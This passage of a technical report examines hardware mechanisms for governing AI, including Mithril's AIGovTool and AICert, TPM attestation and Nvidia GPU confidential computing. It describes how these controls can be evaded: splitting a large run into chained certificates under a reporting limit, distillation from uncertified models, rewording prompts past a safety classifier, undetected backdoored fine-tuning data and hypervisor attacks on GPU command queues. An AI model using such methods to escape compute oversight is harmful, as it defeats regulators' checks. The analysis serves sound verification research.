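An expiry date is easier to enforce here than in an enclave that works alone, because the custodian's server has a reliable clock and can refuse every request after that date. The cutoff is exact only if each query needs separate approval, since a borrower with a batch of queries approved in advance could use them after the lease expires.

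To limit access to named users, the custodian could give each one a private key and have the program reject any request without a valid signature. A valid signature would show that someone had used Dr Smith's key, but not whether Dr Smith was at the keyboard or who read the result.

A ban on harmful purposes fails the test because the purpose is usually not in the request. A clinic and an employer could send COVIDNet the same X-ray and get the same number back, but the clinic might use it to isolate an infectious patient and the employer might use it to turn down a job applicant.

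Requests to a language model reveal more, because someone who wants help with a phishing email often has to describe the email. The custodian could therefore add a classifier to the enclave. This second model would read each prompt and answer and block any it classified as harmful. As with the budget check, the borrower could not remove the classifier.

The privacy that the Future of Life Institute wants for borrowers would make such a classifier harder to manage. A company that runs a model on its own servers can review suspicious conversations, close accounts and correct the classifier's mistakes. If the enclave keeps the borrower's data confidential, the custodian can't see the conversations, and the borrower can try thousands of rewordings until one gets through. The program could send the custodian only the number of blocked prompts, or lock itself after blocking 20. But a hospital's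 poisons unit might trigger the lock with legitimate questions. The borrower could also split a harmful task into parts that each look innocent.

The custodian could at least keep the classifier up to date by refusing requests from older versions of the program. Nvidia had no comparable way to make miners replace the driver that lacked a limiter.

### Slow processors and hardware attacks

The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the demonstration was not necessarily ready for use because it ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for AI, and because some attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures.

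COVIDNet is small enough that the first problem doesn't matter. As a rule of thumb, a language model does about one multiply-add per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 70 billion per token, 12.5 times as many as COVIDNet needs for an X-ray. A 500-token answer takes as much arithmetic as 6,250 X-rays. Companies use GPUs for this work, and SGX does not extend to GPUs. Millet concedes that this makes BlindAI "quite unrealistic" for large language models. The demonstration also provides little evidence about training, since AIGovTool only ran a finished model.

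The institute did not specify which hardware attacks it had in mind. Mithril later examined a claim that someone had extracted secret keys from older Intel processors with SGX. Lauverjat concluded in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that the weakness was real but the extracted keys were encrypted and unusable. Attacks by someone with physical access, covered in a later section, are a greater concern for a design in which the custodian ships the machine to the borrower.

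### What became of the code

The two organisations released AIGovTool under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. In mid-2024 it was still a proof of concept that ran only on SGX processors. Millet said that Mithril planned to make it work with GPUs by the end of the year. Other plans were to let several parties own a model jointly and to add a switch that slows a model down instead of stopping it.

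By then Mithril was already putting its resources into other work. Sifted's *H Company quietly acquires open-source AI agents startup* (2025) reports that in early 2024 Mithril's founder, Daniel Huynh, announced that the company would concentrate on software for building web agents, AI systems that operate websites. H Company, another Paris start-up, bought Mithril in the second half of 2024. H Company's chief executive later told Sifted that it had wanted Mithril for its security work and staff.

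Mithril stopped maintaining BlindAI, and the project's documentation includes a warning against using it for sensitive data. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded in October 2025 that nobody had changed BlindAI's code since March 2024. Its April 2025 record for AIGovTool showed that nobody had changed that code since 30 November 2023, the day the Future of Life Institute announced the project, and that no other developer had made a public copy to build on.

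## Certifying a fine-tuning run with a security chip

In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security released a second demonstration, AICert. Their first, AIGovTool, limited what a borrower could do with a finished model. AICert produces evidence about how a builder fine-tuned a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. The evidence is for a verifier, such as a regulator or a customer, who wants proof of what went into the model.

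The verifier can't confirm how a model was trained by repeating the training, because the same code and data can produce different weights each time and retraining a large model costs too much (Aguirre and Millet, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, 2024). Testing the finished model isn't reliable either. Mithril altered an open model, GPT-J-6B, to spread misinformation, and standard benchmarks did not detect the change (Millet, *AICert v1.0*). AICert therefore gathers its evidence on the machine that does the training.

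### How a TPM's registers work

AICert relies on a TPM, which keeps its measurements in registers that each hold a single hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only hand the TPM a new measurement, and the TPM then computes

new = H(old || measurement)

where H is a hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. The registers that AICert uses for a run start at zero when the machine boots and return to zero only when it restarts.

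Suppose a toy hash H divides a number by 97 and keeps the remainder, and the measurements are 12 and then 34. The register starts at 00, so the TPM first hashes 0012 and gets 12. It then hashes 1234 and gets 70. If the measurements came in the opposite order, the TPM would get 34 and then hash 3412 to get 17. If someone left out the first measurement, the register would end at 34. A verifier who expects 70 would notice either change.

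The toy hash is easy to cheat, though. Someone who left out the 12 could add an invented measurement of 65, because 3465 also leaves a remainder of 70. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find a measurement that gives the register its expected value, so removing or reordering entries would be noticed.

The verifier can't recover the measurements from the final value, so it also needs a list of them. It recomputes the chain from zero using the list and compares the result with the value the TPM signed. The builder can supply the list, since a false one would produce a result that doesn't match.

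### From boot to certificate

The example in Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), the tool's documentation, fine-tunes TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 2,000 instructions with sample answers. By default it uses an Azure machine with one Nvidia A100 GPU. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* gives the register numbers for most of the run:

1. **Configuration.** The builder writes a file that names an exact version of the starting model, an exact version of the dataset and the training settings.
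2. **Boot.** AICert rents the machine and starts it from Mithril's operating-system image. Registers 0 to 3 record the firmware, and register 4 records the kernel and start-up files. Registers 12 and 13 have to stay at zero, which shows that nobody added start-up options or system extensions.
3. **First check.** Mithril's server program on the machine hashes its own certificate into register 15. The builder's computer then requests a signed report from the TPM and drops the connection if the software is not what it expects.
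4. **Inputs.** The server program downloads the starting model and the data, and hashes the inputs into register 14.
5. **Training.** Axolotl, an open-source fine-tuning program, does the training with no outside connection, so it can't fetch a different model or extra data.
6. **Outputs.** The server program hashes the final weights into register 8.
7. **Certificate.** The TPM signs all the register values, and AICert returns them to the builder with the new model.

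Mithril says none of this slows the training. The TPM signs whatever hashes the server program sends it and doesn't monitor the training itself. The evidence therefore depends on the earlier measurements, which would reveal if a builder had altered Mithril's software to hash one dataset and train on another.

The demonstration uses Azure's virtual TPM, which is software that behaves like a security chip, rather than a separate physical chip. Mithril Security lists the cloud provider among the parties that everyone has to trust. The certificate is evidence that a builder who rents from Microsoft hasn't lied about the fine-tuning run, but it would be much weaker evidence if the builder ran the cloud.

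### What the certificate proves

A verifier who trusts Microsoft and Mithril's software learns that a particular run produced these weights from this starting model, code and data. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* explains that AICert can compare the boot registers with known values, but that registers 8, 14 and 15 have none. The verifier has to check those three manually against hashes of the actual files. Without that check, the verifier knows only that Mithril's software trained some model.

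The example identifies the model and dataset by SHA-1 hashes, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A builder who prepares the data could in principle make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash. Using SHA-256 would prevent this.

Aguirre and Millet claim more than the certificate can prove when they write that a verifier can attest that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. They also concede that the project has not yet addressed how to detect poisoned models and datasets. If 20 of the 2,000 examples taught TinyLlama to write insecure code whenever a prompt contained a certain word, AICert would still issue a valid certificate. If someone later found those 20 examples, the certificate would help by identifying a model trained on them. The certificate does not cover TinyLlama's original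 training, so a backdoor introduced then would also go unnoticed.

The certificate includes a figure for the computation used, which comes from the training software, not from a meter on the GPU. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through the data takes about 2.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations if the examples average 200 tokens. O'Gara and colleagues cite a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, nearly 40 billion times as many.

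Whatever the figure, it covers only one run. AICert makes a certificate only when the builder asks for one, so the builder could train ten versions of a model and certify only the one that looks best, or train a different model on another machine without certifying it.

### One large run, three small certificates

Imagine a rule that developers must report any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a developer who wants to use 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> without reporting it. The developer trains for a while, stops, and uses the resulting weights as the starting model for the next run. A more capable version of AICert might then issue these certificates, with each set of weights identified by the first characters of its hash:

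| Certificate | Starting weights | Data | Operations | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3f… | First third | 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | a1… |
| **2** | a1… | Second third | 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | b7… |
| **3** | b7… | Last third | 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | c4… |

All three certificates are accurate, and every run is under the limit. A regulator with all three could link the runs by matching a1 with a1 and b7 with b7, then add up the operations. To avoid this, the developer would submit only the third, which shows a modest run starting from a model the regulator has never seen.

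The regulator could respond by applying the limit to a model's whole history. It would reject any certificate whose starting weights lack their own certificate, back to the random numbers with which training begins. This would also stop a developer who changed a single weight between runs to break the match, because the changed file would have no certificate.

A developer could also split a run in parallel. O'Gara and colleagues describe doing this with supposedly separate clusters, which each train on part of the data and exchange only averaged updates. The regulator could trace this too, but only if every exchange left a record.

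Certificates don't help when the extra computation doesn't enter the certified run as weights. The developer could train a large model on uncertified machines, have it write a million worked answers, and fine-tune a small model on them in a certified run. The certificate would contain an accurate hash of the answers but no record of the computation used to produce them. The developer could also use the large model in-house and never apply for a certificate.

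AICert could not certify any of the runs in the table, because it certifies a single machine and cuts off that machine's connections during training. One A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 200 years for each run, so developers spread runs of this size over thousands of GPUs in many servers, which exchange results throughout training. A certificate for 1,000 servers would have to combine 1,000 reports and show that the servers had received updates only from one another. Identifying the training data would also be difficult, because in some large runs only some of the GPUs handle it directly. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open research question.

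### A prototype that nobody seems to maintain

Aguirre and Millet acknowledged other limits. AICert worked only for fine-tuning, only on Azure, and only with data that was publicly available online. A hospital, for example, could not have used it to fine-tune a model on its patients' records. No third party had audited AICert, and its robustness was untested. The partners planned to add support for Azure's GPU enclaves first, and Mithril hoped eventually to cover full training.

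They probably did neither. Mithril Security last changed AICert's public code on 25 June 2024, a month before the announcement, and Ecosyste.ms showed nothing newer in mid-2025. Mithril had already turned to web agents when it released the tool. RAND included AICert in a list of available security tools in August 2025, but repeated Mithril's warning not to use it in production.

### Accounting for every chip

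Later proposals are meant to fill the gap that the divided run exposes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that declared uses of computing are what the operator says they are from checking that there are no undeclared uses. AICert is designed for only the first kind of check.

Baker and colleagues want certificates to be authentic and to cover every workload. The chip's own system software would write them, and the operator could neither decline nor delete them. That software would have to stay in place at all times, or the operator could replace it, run a secret job and put it back. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to detect such a swap, including a hardware counter that registers every firmware change, checks at random times, and electricity meters outside the chip.

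The verifier could then compare the chip-hours covered by the certificates with the total available. A cluster of 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the certificates cover 500,000, the chips either stood idle for the other 220,000 or did work the operator has not declared. O'Gara and colleagues propose a meter on each chip that counts clock cycles or some other measure of activity and signs the result, which would help the verifier distinguish idle time from undeclared work.

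A regulator who knows the total still can't tell whether three jobs belonged to one model, so O'Gara and colleagues also want evidence of which chips were connected. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and would check the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it. A regulator could use the same mechanism to cap the number of connected chips. However, a few compromised chips might be enough to defeat it by passing averaged updates between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Developers are also getting better at training over slow connections between distant sites, which would make such links harder to find.

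This accounting doesn't cover data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. For those, Baker and colleagues suggest methods such as whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and chips that don't work without permission. They also doubt that the security features in current AI chips would withstand attacks by a determined state.

*PAL*M* (2026) improves on AICert's narrower task. It describes a prototype that uses Intel's confidential virtual machines and an Nvidia H100 GPU to certify fine-tuning and other operations without showing the verifier the data or the model, so the data need not be public. A TPM register's result depends on the order in which items arrive, which is awkward for training programs that read their examples at random. *PAL*M* instead uses a hash that depends on which items the program read and how often, but not on their order.

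*AIBoMGen* (2026) does not use an enclave. Its training platform accepts the builder's data and settings but not their code, which could falsify the record. The verifier has to trust whoever runs the platform, and researchers can't use it to try new training methods.

*OVIG* (2026) takes its evidence from the training itself. It compares gradients, the calculated adjustments to a model's weights, and allows for the small numerical differences that make training hard to repeat exactly. It treats hardware attestation as "an important but incomplete trust boundary", partly because attackers can still break into AI workloads on trusted hardware.

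Better records might eventually support claims about more than the number of operations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that such records could show whether a developer had trained a model to follow a particular written "constitution", but it leaves open how to check this without exposing confidential information.

For large training runs, all of this remains research. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026, lists assurance of training as a direction for future work. Participants thought it more practical for now to prove which version of a model is answering questions. The summary also describes current confidential computing as generally unsuitable for large-scale training. At the workshop, Baker outlined an alternative that might avoid replacing existing chips. A data centre would have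 to prove either what its memory contains or that it has erased that memory. If a machine has to fill its memory with data from the verifier, it has no room left for an undeclared model.

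## Confidential computing on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs

The Intel enclave that held COVIDNet did not extend beyond the processor. A program inside it had to send the weights outside to use a GPU, and whoever controlled the machine could then read them. Nvidia addressed this with the H100, a data-centre GPU from its Hopper generation that can join a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. This lets a large model run at GPU speed without leaving the enclave. Nvidia gave customers early access to the feature in July 2023.

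### A GPU with its own root of trust

Like the iPhone's chip, each H100 has a secret in its fuses. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that Nvidia burns a unique private key into every GPU, keeps the public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture. Nertney's wording implies that, unlike with Apple's chip, such copies exist for a time, so customers would have to trust the factory to destroy them.

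Several small processors on the GPU share the security work. Nvidia has published little about them, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University inferred the processors' roles from patents, Nvidia's talks and experiments on an H100 (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

| Part | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **Foundation Security Processor** | GPU | Starts early and checks Nvidia's signature on the GPU's main firmware |
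| **GPU System Processor** | GPU | Manages the GPU and agrees encryption keys with the driver |
| **SEC2** | GPU | Sets up the protected area of memory, signs attestation reports and erases memory |
| **Copy engines** | GPU | Move data in and out of the protected area, decrypting and encrypting them on the way |
| **Nvidia's driver** | Confidential virtual machine on the CPU | Sends commands to the GPU and handles the keys on the CPU side |

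To form an enclave, the GPU needs a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines, such as one with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The GPU's driver has to run inside the confidential virtual machine because it holds the encryption keys for everything that passes between the two chips. Anyone who broke into the virtual machine could therefore command the GPU as well.

### From power-on to the first answer

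Suppose a custodian wants to run its model on a borrower's server. The borrower controls the hypervisor and can start, stop or reset any part of the machine. The sequence is roughly this:

1. **Confidential mode.** The borrower switches the mode on and resets the GPU. The GPU blocks access to its memory until its firmware has erased what was there, then sets up a firewall against the rest of the machine.
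2. **Virtual machine.** The borrower starts a confidential virtual machine from the custodian's software. The CPU measures that software and encrypts the virtual machine's memory.
3. **Firmware.** The driver sends the GPU its main firmware. The Foundation Security Processor checks Nvidia's signature before letting it run.
4. **Session keys.** The driver and the GPU System Processor carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each side sends a public value and both compute the same secret without transmitting it. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it, for different channels and directions.
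5. **GPU attestation.** Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a signed report with room for 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. The software makes the usual certificate check and comparison, using values Nvidia publishes for that version, and confirms that Nvidia has not revoked the GPU's certificates.
6. **CPU attestation.** The CPU signs a report on the virtual machine itself. The custodian, or a service it trusts, checks this report together with the GPU's.
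7. **Release.** The custodian sends the virtual machine the key to the weights, and the model can start answering.

The encrypted session exists before either attestation is complete, but the driver does not accept work yet. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that programs may run on the GPU only after it has passed attestation.

The custodian needs both the GPU's report and the CPU's. The GPU's report shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running known firmware in confidential mode. Nvidia's published values cannot include the hash of a program the custodian wrote, so a limit of 10,000 answers has to be in the software that the CPU measures. A CPU report alone would not show whether the virtual machine was about to send the weights to an unprotected GPU.

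A setting in the driver holds back work until the GPU has been attested. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), either Nvidia's attestation software or the user can mark the GPU as ready. A cloud customer protecting its own data harms only itself if it skips the check. A custodian, however, would have to supply a virtual machine whose software never skips the check, and use the CPU's measurement to confirm that the borrower has not changed that software.

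Nvidia also offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption but re-enables performance counters, which record how the GPU is being used. In that mode the ready setting is already on. However, the GPU's report identifies the mode and attestation fails, so a custodian that requires a valid report will not release the weights to that GPU.

### Where the weights are encrypted

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte. It would fit on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, leaving little room for anything else. On its way from the borrower's disk to the GPU, the model passes through these places:

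| Place | State of the weights | What the borrower can get |
|---|---|---|
| **Disk** | Encrypted with the custodian's key | Unreadable data |
| **The virtual machine's memory** | Encrypted by the CPU with the virtual machine's key | Unreadable data |
| **Inside the CPU, while the driver prepares the transfer** | Readable by the virtual machine's software | Nothing, unless the CPU's isolation fails |
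| **Shared memory, known as a bounce buffer** | Encrypted with a session key | Unreadable data |
| **PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU** | Encrypted with the same session key | Unreadable data |
| **The GPU's protected memory** | Not encrypted | Nothing, unless the firewall fails or someone opens the package |

The bounce buffer is needed because the CPU blocks the GPU from reading the virtual machine's private memory. The driver encrypts a piece of the model and puts it in memory that anyone on the machine can read. A copy engine fetches it, decrypts it and writes it into the protected area. When results go back to the CPU, the GPU encrypts them and the driver decrypts them.

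Each piece carries a tag computed with the session key, because encryption alone would not stop the borrower from altering the piece in transit. If the borrower changes a single byte, the tag no longer matches and the transfer fails. To stop the borrower from resending an old piece, both sides also keep a counter that changes the encryption of every message. A message recorded at count 500 fails if someone resends it at count 501.

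The last row of the table needs explanation because sources disagree on whether GPU memory is encrypted. Nvidia left the H100's memory unencrypted because it sits in the same package as the processor, where Nvidia considers it out of reach of common probing tools. Gu and colleagues also state that code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory when the GPU uses them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory as well, which is wrong for the H100. The paper's own detailed list of what Nvidia encrypts includes the connections between chips but not the memory.

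Nvidia is less explicit about whether the B200, the H100's successor from the Blackwell generation, encrypts its memory. Nvidia's release notes say that another Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts traffic to its external memory chips, but they mention no such encryption for the B200 or the Hopper generation. The B200's memory, like the H100's, is inside the package, so Nvidia very probably leaves it unencrypted too.

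Administrator rights don't let a borrower read the protected area, because the GPU's firewall blocks the CPU from reading it. Someone who opened the chip package and reached the connections inside could read the weights. Nvidia does not intend the design to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Gu and colleagues describe such an attack as difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

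Larger models have to be split across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. To support this on Hopper, Nvidia offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns a server's eight GPUs and four switches to a single confidential virtual machine. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not among the GPUs themselves. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia left that traffic unencrypted for performance reasons.

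A hospital renting GPUs from a large cloud company may accept this gap, even though a technician could in principle tap a connection inside the server. A custodian has more reason to worry if the borrower owns the server and can work on it for weeks.

Blackwell adds hardware encryption of NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur described the feature in August 2025, but Nvidia still supported only one B200 per confidential virtual machine, according to its release notes from that month. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models across eight B200s with NVLink encryption on.

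Nvidia also plans to remove the bounce buffer on Blackwell. The CPU and GPU would encrypt the PCIe connection in hardware, and the virtual machine could then let a GPU it had verified read its private memory directly. This would speed up transfers and give programmers fewer chances to put unencrypted data in shared memory. The CPU, the GPU and the software all have to support the change, and Asad and Grunseid did not yet have it on their system.

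The newest generation is Vera Rubin. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack whose 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and connections form a single protected domain. Nvidia says the rack protects the contents of memory but does not say whether it encrypts them.

| | H100 (Hopper) | B200 (Blackwell) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPUs in one enclave** | 1, or 8 in Protected PCIe mode | Up to 8 | 72 |
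| **CPU-to-GPU traffic** | Encrypted through bounce buffers | Encrypted through bounce buffers, with direct access planned | Inside the protected domain |
| **GPU-to-GPU traffic** | Not encrypted | Encrypted | Inside the protected domain |
| **Memory in the GPU package** | Not encrypted | Very probably not encrypted | Protected, method not specified |

With an H100 or B200, a custodian relies on Intel or AMD to attest the CPU and on Nvidia to attest the GPU, so a dishonest or careless company could undermine only its own attestation. Vera Rubin uses Nvidia's own CPUs, so the custodian would presumably rely on Nvidia for both.

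### How much outsiders can check

Gu and colleagues could not look inside the GPU, so they studied what went into and out of it. They modified the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, recorded its commands, and examined the shared memory as a hostile hypervisor would.

To test the firewall, researchers read the entire 16-megabyte window through which the CPU can normally read the GPU's settings. They read it four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on. With it on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, which suggests that the firewall hides nearly everything. But 1,042 locations still returned a value. Nvidia has not published what most of the GPU's settings do, so the researchers could not tell whether these values were harmless management data, such as temperatures, or something more revealing.

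They also found that some of the data exchanged between the driver and the GPU is unprotected. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU System Processor but not the labels on the queue that holds them. A hostile hypervisor can find that queue by scanning memory for a page that begins with its own address. It can then see when the driver sends a command, and may be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the markers that show which one is next. The GPU's signal that it has finished erasing memory is also unprotected, because SEC2 can decrypt messages but cannot encrypt them.

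None of this exposed a model's weights. However, weights travel through CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collect session keys and call an encryption library, but could not follow the data. They marked both the secrecy of this path and its protection from tampering as unknown, and they call their account of how CUDA protects weights "reasoned speculation".

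Even basic facts about the design were hard to establish. For example, Nvidia's engineers said in a talk that the Foundation Security Processor handles attestation, while the company's patents describe SEC2 doing it. Gu and colleagues note that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. But a rival government that had to rely on these chips to verify an agreement might be more concerned, because it would be trusting a foreign company's unpublished firmware.

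The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the exposed labels and signals. They tested a single H100 with driver versions that Nvidia has since replaced, so current systems may differ.

### The cost of running models

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same models with and without confidential computing on one server with eight B200s. When they configured the software well, confidential computing reduced throughput by about 1% to 3%. With unmodified software, the loss was often 30% to 40%. A company that needs 100 GPUs without confidential computing would need about 103 at a 3% loss and about 164 at a 39% loss.

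The GPU's arithmetic is almost as fast as before, because the weights are already in its memory in readable form. Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from communication with the CPU. A GPU runs small programs called kernels, and the CPU has to submit each one. Submitting a kernel took 3.45 microseconds without confidential computing and 15.7 with it, because each command then has to cross the encrypted channel to the GPU System Processor.

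An extra 12 microseconds per submission adds up when a language model writes text, because the model produces one token at a time and each token can require nearly 200 submissions. For one long calculation, the delay is negligible. Asad and Grunseid measured the effect with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, on eight requests at once. Each step, which produced one token for every request, took 4.51 milliseconds without confidential computing and 6.79 with it. The difference of 2.28 milliseconds is about what 185 submissions would add at 12 microseconds each. Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 tokens per second to 1,179.

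Nvidia's CUDA graphs reduce this overhead by recording the whole sequence of kernels once, so that the GPU can replay it with a single submission. In a simplified test with 181 submissions per step, confidential computing added 3.7 milliseconds to each step without a CUDA graph and less than 0.1 milliseconds with one. Serving more requests at once also helps, since each step then does more work for the same number of submissions.

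SGLang, another common program for running models, slowed down for a different reason. It normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next, but confidential computing forces the GPU to wait for the copy to finish. With 64 requests at once, a small model's throughput dropped by 39%, and the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate background process. With that and other changes, the loss on a single GPU was usually about 1% or less, although they measured this with a larger model.

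Encrypting traffic between GPUs causes a slowdown that software cannot remove. For a large model giving answers of typical length, the slowdown was about 3% on eight B200s and 1.5% on four. It rose to 14% on eight GPUs when the answers were only 256 tokens long, because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, which takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

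Other measurements broadly agree. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found performance losses of 4% to 8% on H100s, which shrank with larger inputs and more simultaneous requests. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises up to 98% of normal performance on the B300, a later Blackwell chip, but its detailed results show losses of 1% to 7.5%.

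Loading a model is much slower in confidential mode, but happens only once. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds of 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with about 52 without encryption. The 70-gigabyte model would take 7 to 20 seconds to reach the GPU instead of less than two. Neither this delay nor a performance loss of a few per cent would deter a custodian with valuable weights. Training slows down more, as the next section describes.

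### Built to protect a tenant from a cloud operator

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia wanted to prevent the host from reading or altering the code and data in a virtual machine. The host is typically a cloud company, and the customer who rents the machine is its tenant. Nvidia's *Release Notes* for a related software package add the goal of protecting models on infrastructure that the models' owners do not trust.

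This design suits model leasing well. The custodian takes the tenant's role, because its software runs in the virtual machine, and the borrower takes the cloud company's. A program like AIGovTool could move from Intel's older enclaves to a B200 and enforce the same limits on a far larger model. The custodian would still have to supply that program, with its budget and off-switch, and a service that releases the key, which a later section covers.

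Confidential computing is poorly suited to enforcing rules about training. A developer training its own model is the tenant, and often owns the machine as well. It chooses the software in the virtual machine, so the enclave protects whatever the developer runs. A regulator would be an outsider, with no more access than the cloud company. Confidential mode also removes evidence that a regulator might have used. Nvidia disables the performance counters because they could reveal what a tenant is doing, and limits remote management to basic information about the card's health.

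The developer can also leave confidential mode off, because the host controls that setting, and a B200 without it trains models at full speed. Enforcing rules on such a developer would require a chip licence, or a chip that runs only approved software. Nvidia's attestation report lacks the usage count and the evidence of connected chips that O'Gara and colleagues propose.

A usage count would have to survive a reset, but Nvidia designed the reset to erase the GPU's memory and session keys so that none of one tenant's work remains for the next.

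## What enclaves cost when models are trained

The models in the Future of Life Institute's two demonstrations had 8.8 million and 1.1 billion parameters, far fewer than the models regulators are mostly concerned with. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms.

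An enclave on an ordinary processor, such as the one AIGovTool used, is too slow for a run of that size. Assuming a round figure of 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, a server processor would need 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> seconds, or about 63,000 years. Finishing in 90 days would take about 257,000 processors that never had to wait for one another. At ten times the assumed speed, one processor would still need about 6,300 years. Training on this scale therefore requires many GPUs.

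### Why training involves so much communication

When a GPU runs a trained model, the weights stay fixed, so the machine can load them once and leave them in place. Training changes the weights at every step. In data parallelism, the simplest way to share the work, each GPU has a full copy of the model and uses different examples to calculate gradients, or adjustments to the weights. The GPUs then have to add their gradients together and all apply the same total, or their copies of the model would no longer match.

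They usually do the addition with a method called ring all-reduce. Suppose three GPUs, A, B and C, are training a model with only three weights. A's gradients are 1, 2 and 3, B's are 4, 5 and 6, and C's are 7, 8 and 9, so the totals should be 12, 15 and 18. Each GPU sends one number per round to the next GPU in the ring:

| Round | A sends to B | B sends to C | C sends to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 5 | 9 |
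| **2** | 3 + 9 = 12 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| **3** | 15 | 18 | 12 |
| **4** | 12 | 15 | 18 |

In rounds 1 and 2, each GPU adds the number it receives to its own gradient for the same weight. After round 2, A has the finished total for the second weight (2 + 13 = 15), B has the third and C has the first. In rounds 3 and 4, the GPUs pass these totals around until each has all three.

In a real run, each of these numbers is a chunk of perhaps millions of gradients. A ring of n GPUs needs 2(n − 1) rounds. If the ring is large, each GPU sends nearly twice the size of its gradients in total.

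If the connections between GPUs are not trusted, each GPU has to encrypt every chunk it sends and compute a tag that would reveal tampering, and decrypt and check every chunk it receives. Even a GPU only passing on a finished total has to decrypt it and encrypt it again for the next GPU. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, count 4(n − 1) of these operations per GPU for each all-reduce across n GPUs, or 12 with four GPUs and 28 with eight.

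One training step can also include many all-reduces. Training software collects gradients in buckets and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full, so that the GPUs can communicate while they calculate the remaining gradients. Lee and colleagues recorded 142 all-reduces per step for GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. With four GPUs, each GPU therefore has to encrypt or decrypt 1,704 times per step. Without encryption, these exchanges add at most 2.6% to the time because they overlap with the calculations.

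### An emulation on Hopper GPUs

Lee and colleagues at the University of Southern California wanted to know how much encrypted exchanges would slow down training on H100s. They could not measure this directly because Nvidia had not released a driver that supported such exchanges, so they wrote their own encryption code, which ran on the GPUs alongside the training.

With four GPUs, a training step took an average of 8.68 times as long with enclaves as without them across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. With eight GPUs, the average rose to 16 times and the GPT-2-XL figure to 81.8 times, with encryption and checking taking up 98.8% of each GPT-2-XL step.

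Much of this came from sending many small buckets. By default, GPT-2-XL needed 145 transfers per step. Lee and colleagues cut this to nine by raising the bucket size setting to 400 megabytes. Each transfer then had 1.6 times the security overhead, but the total overhead fell by 90%. Doubling the setting to 800 megabytes saved only one more transfer and greatly increased the overhead of each. With the best setting, GPT-2-XL on four GPUs was still 3.03 times slower than without encryption.

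These figures probably overstate the slowdown a developer would face. GPT-2-XL ran with only one example per GPU at a time, so the GPUs did very little calculation between data exchanges. ResNet-50, an image model that processed 1,024 pictures per GPU at a time, took 3.29 times as long on four GPUs, even before any tuning.

The encryption code is another source of doubt. Lee and colleagues compared it with a real H100 in confidential mode, but they used a single GPU, so the test did not include traffic between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown. In that test, the times for language models differed by only 1.3% on average.

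H100 customers could not buy the arrangement that Lee and colleagues emulated, either. Nvidia's eight-GPU mode for Hopper leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted and, according to Lee and colleagues, loses very little speed. A developer with H100s therefore had to choose between fast training and encrypted connections between its GPUs.

### A measurement on eight B200s

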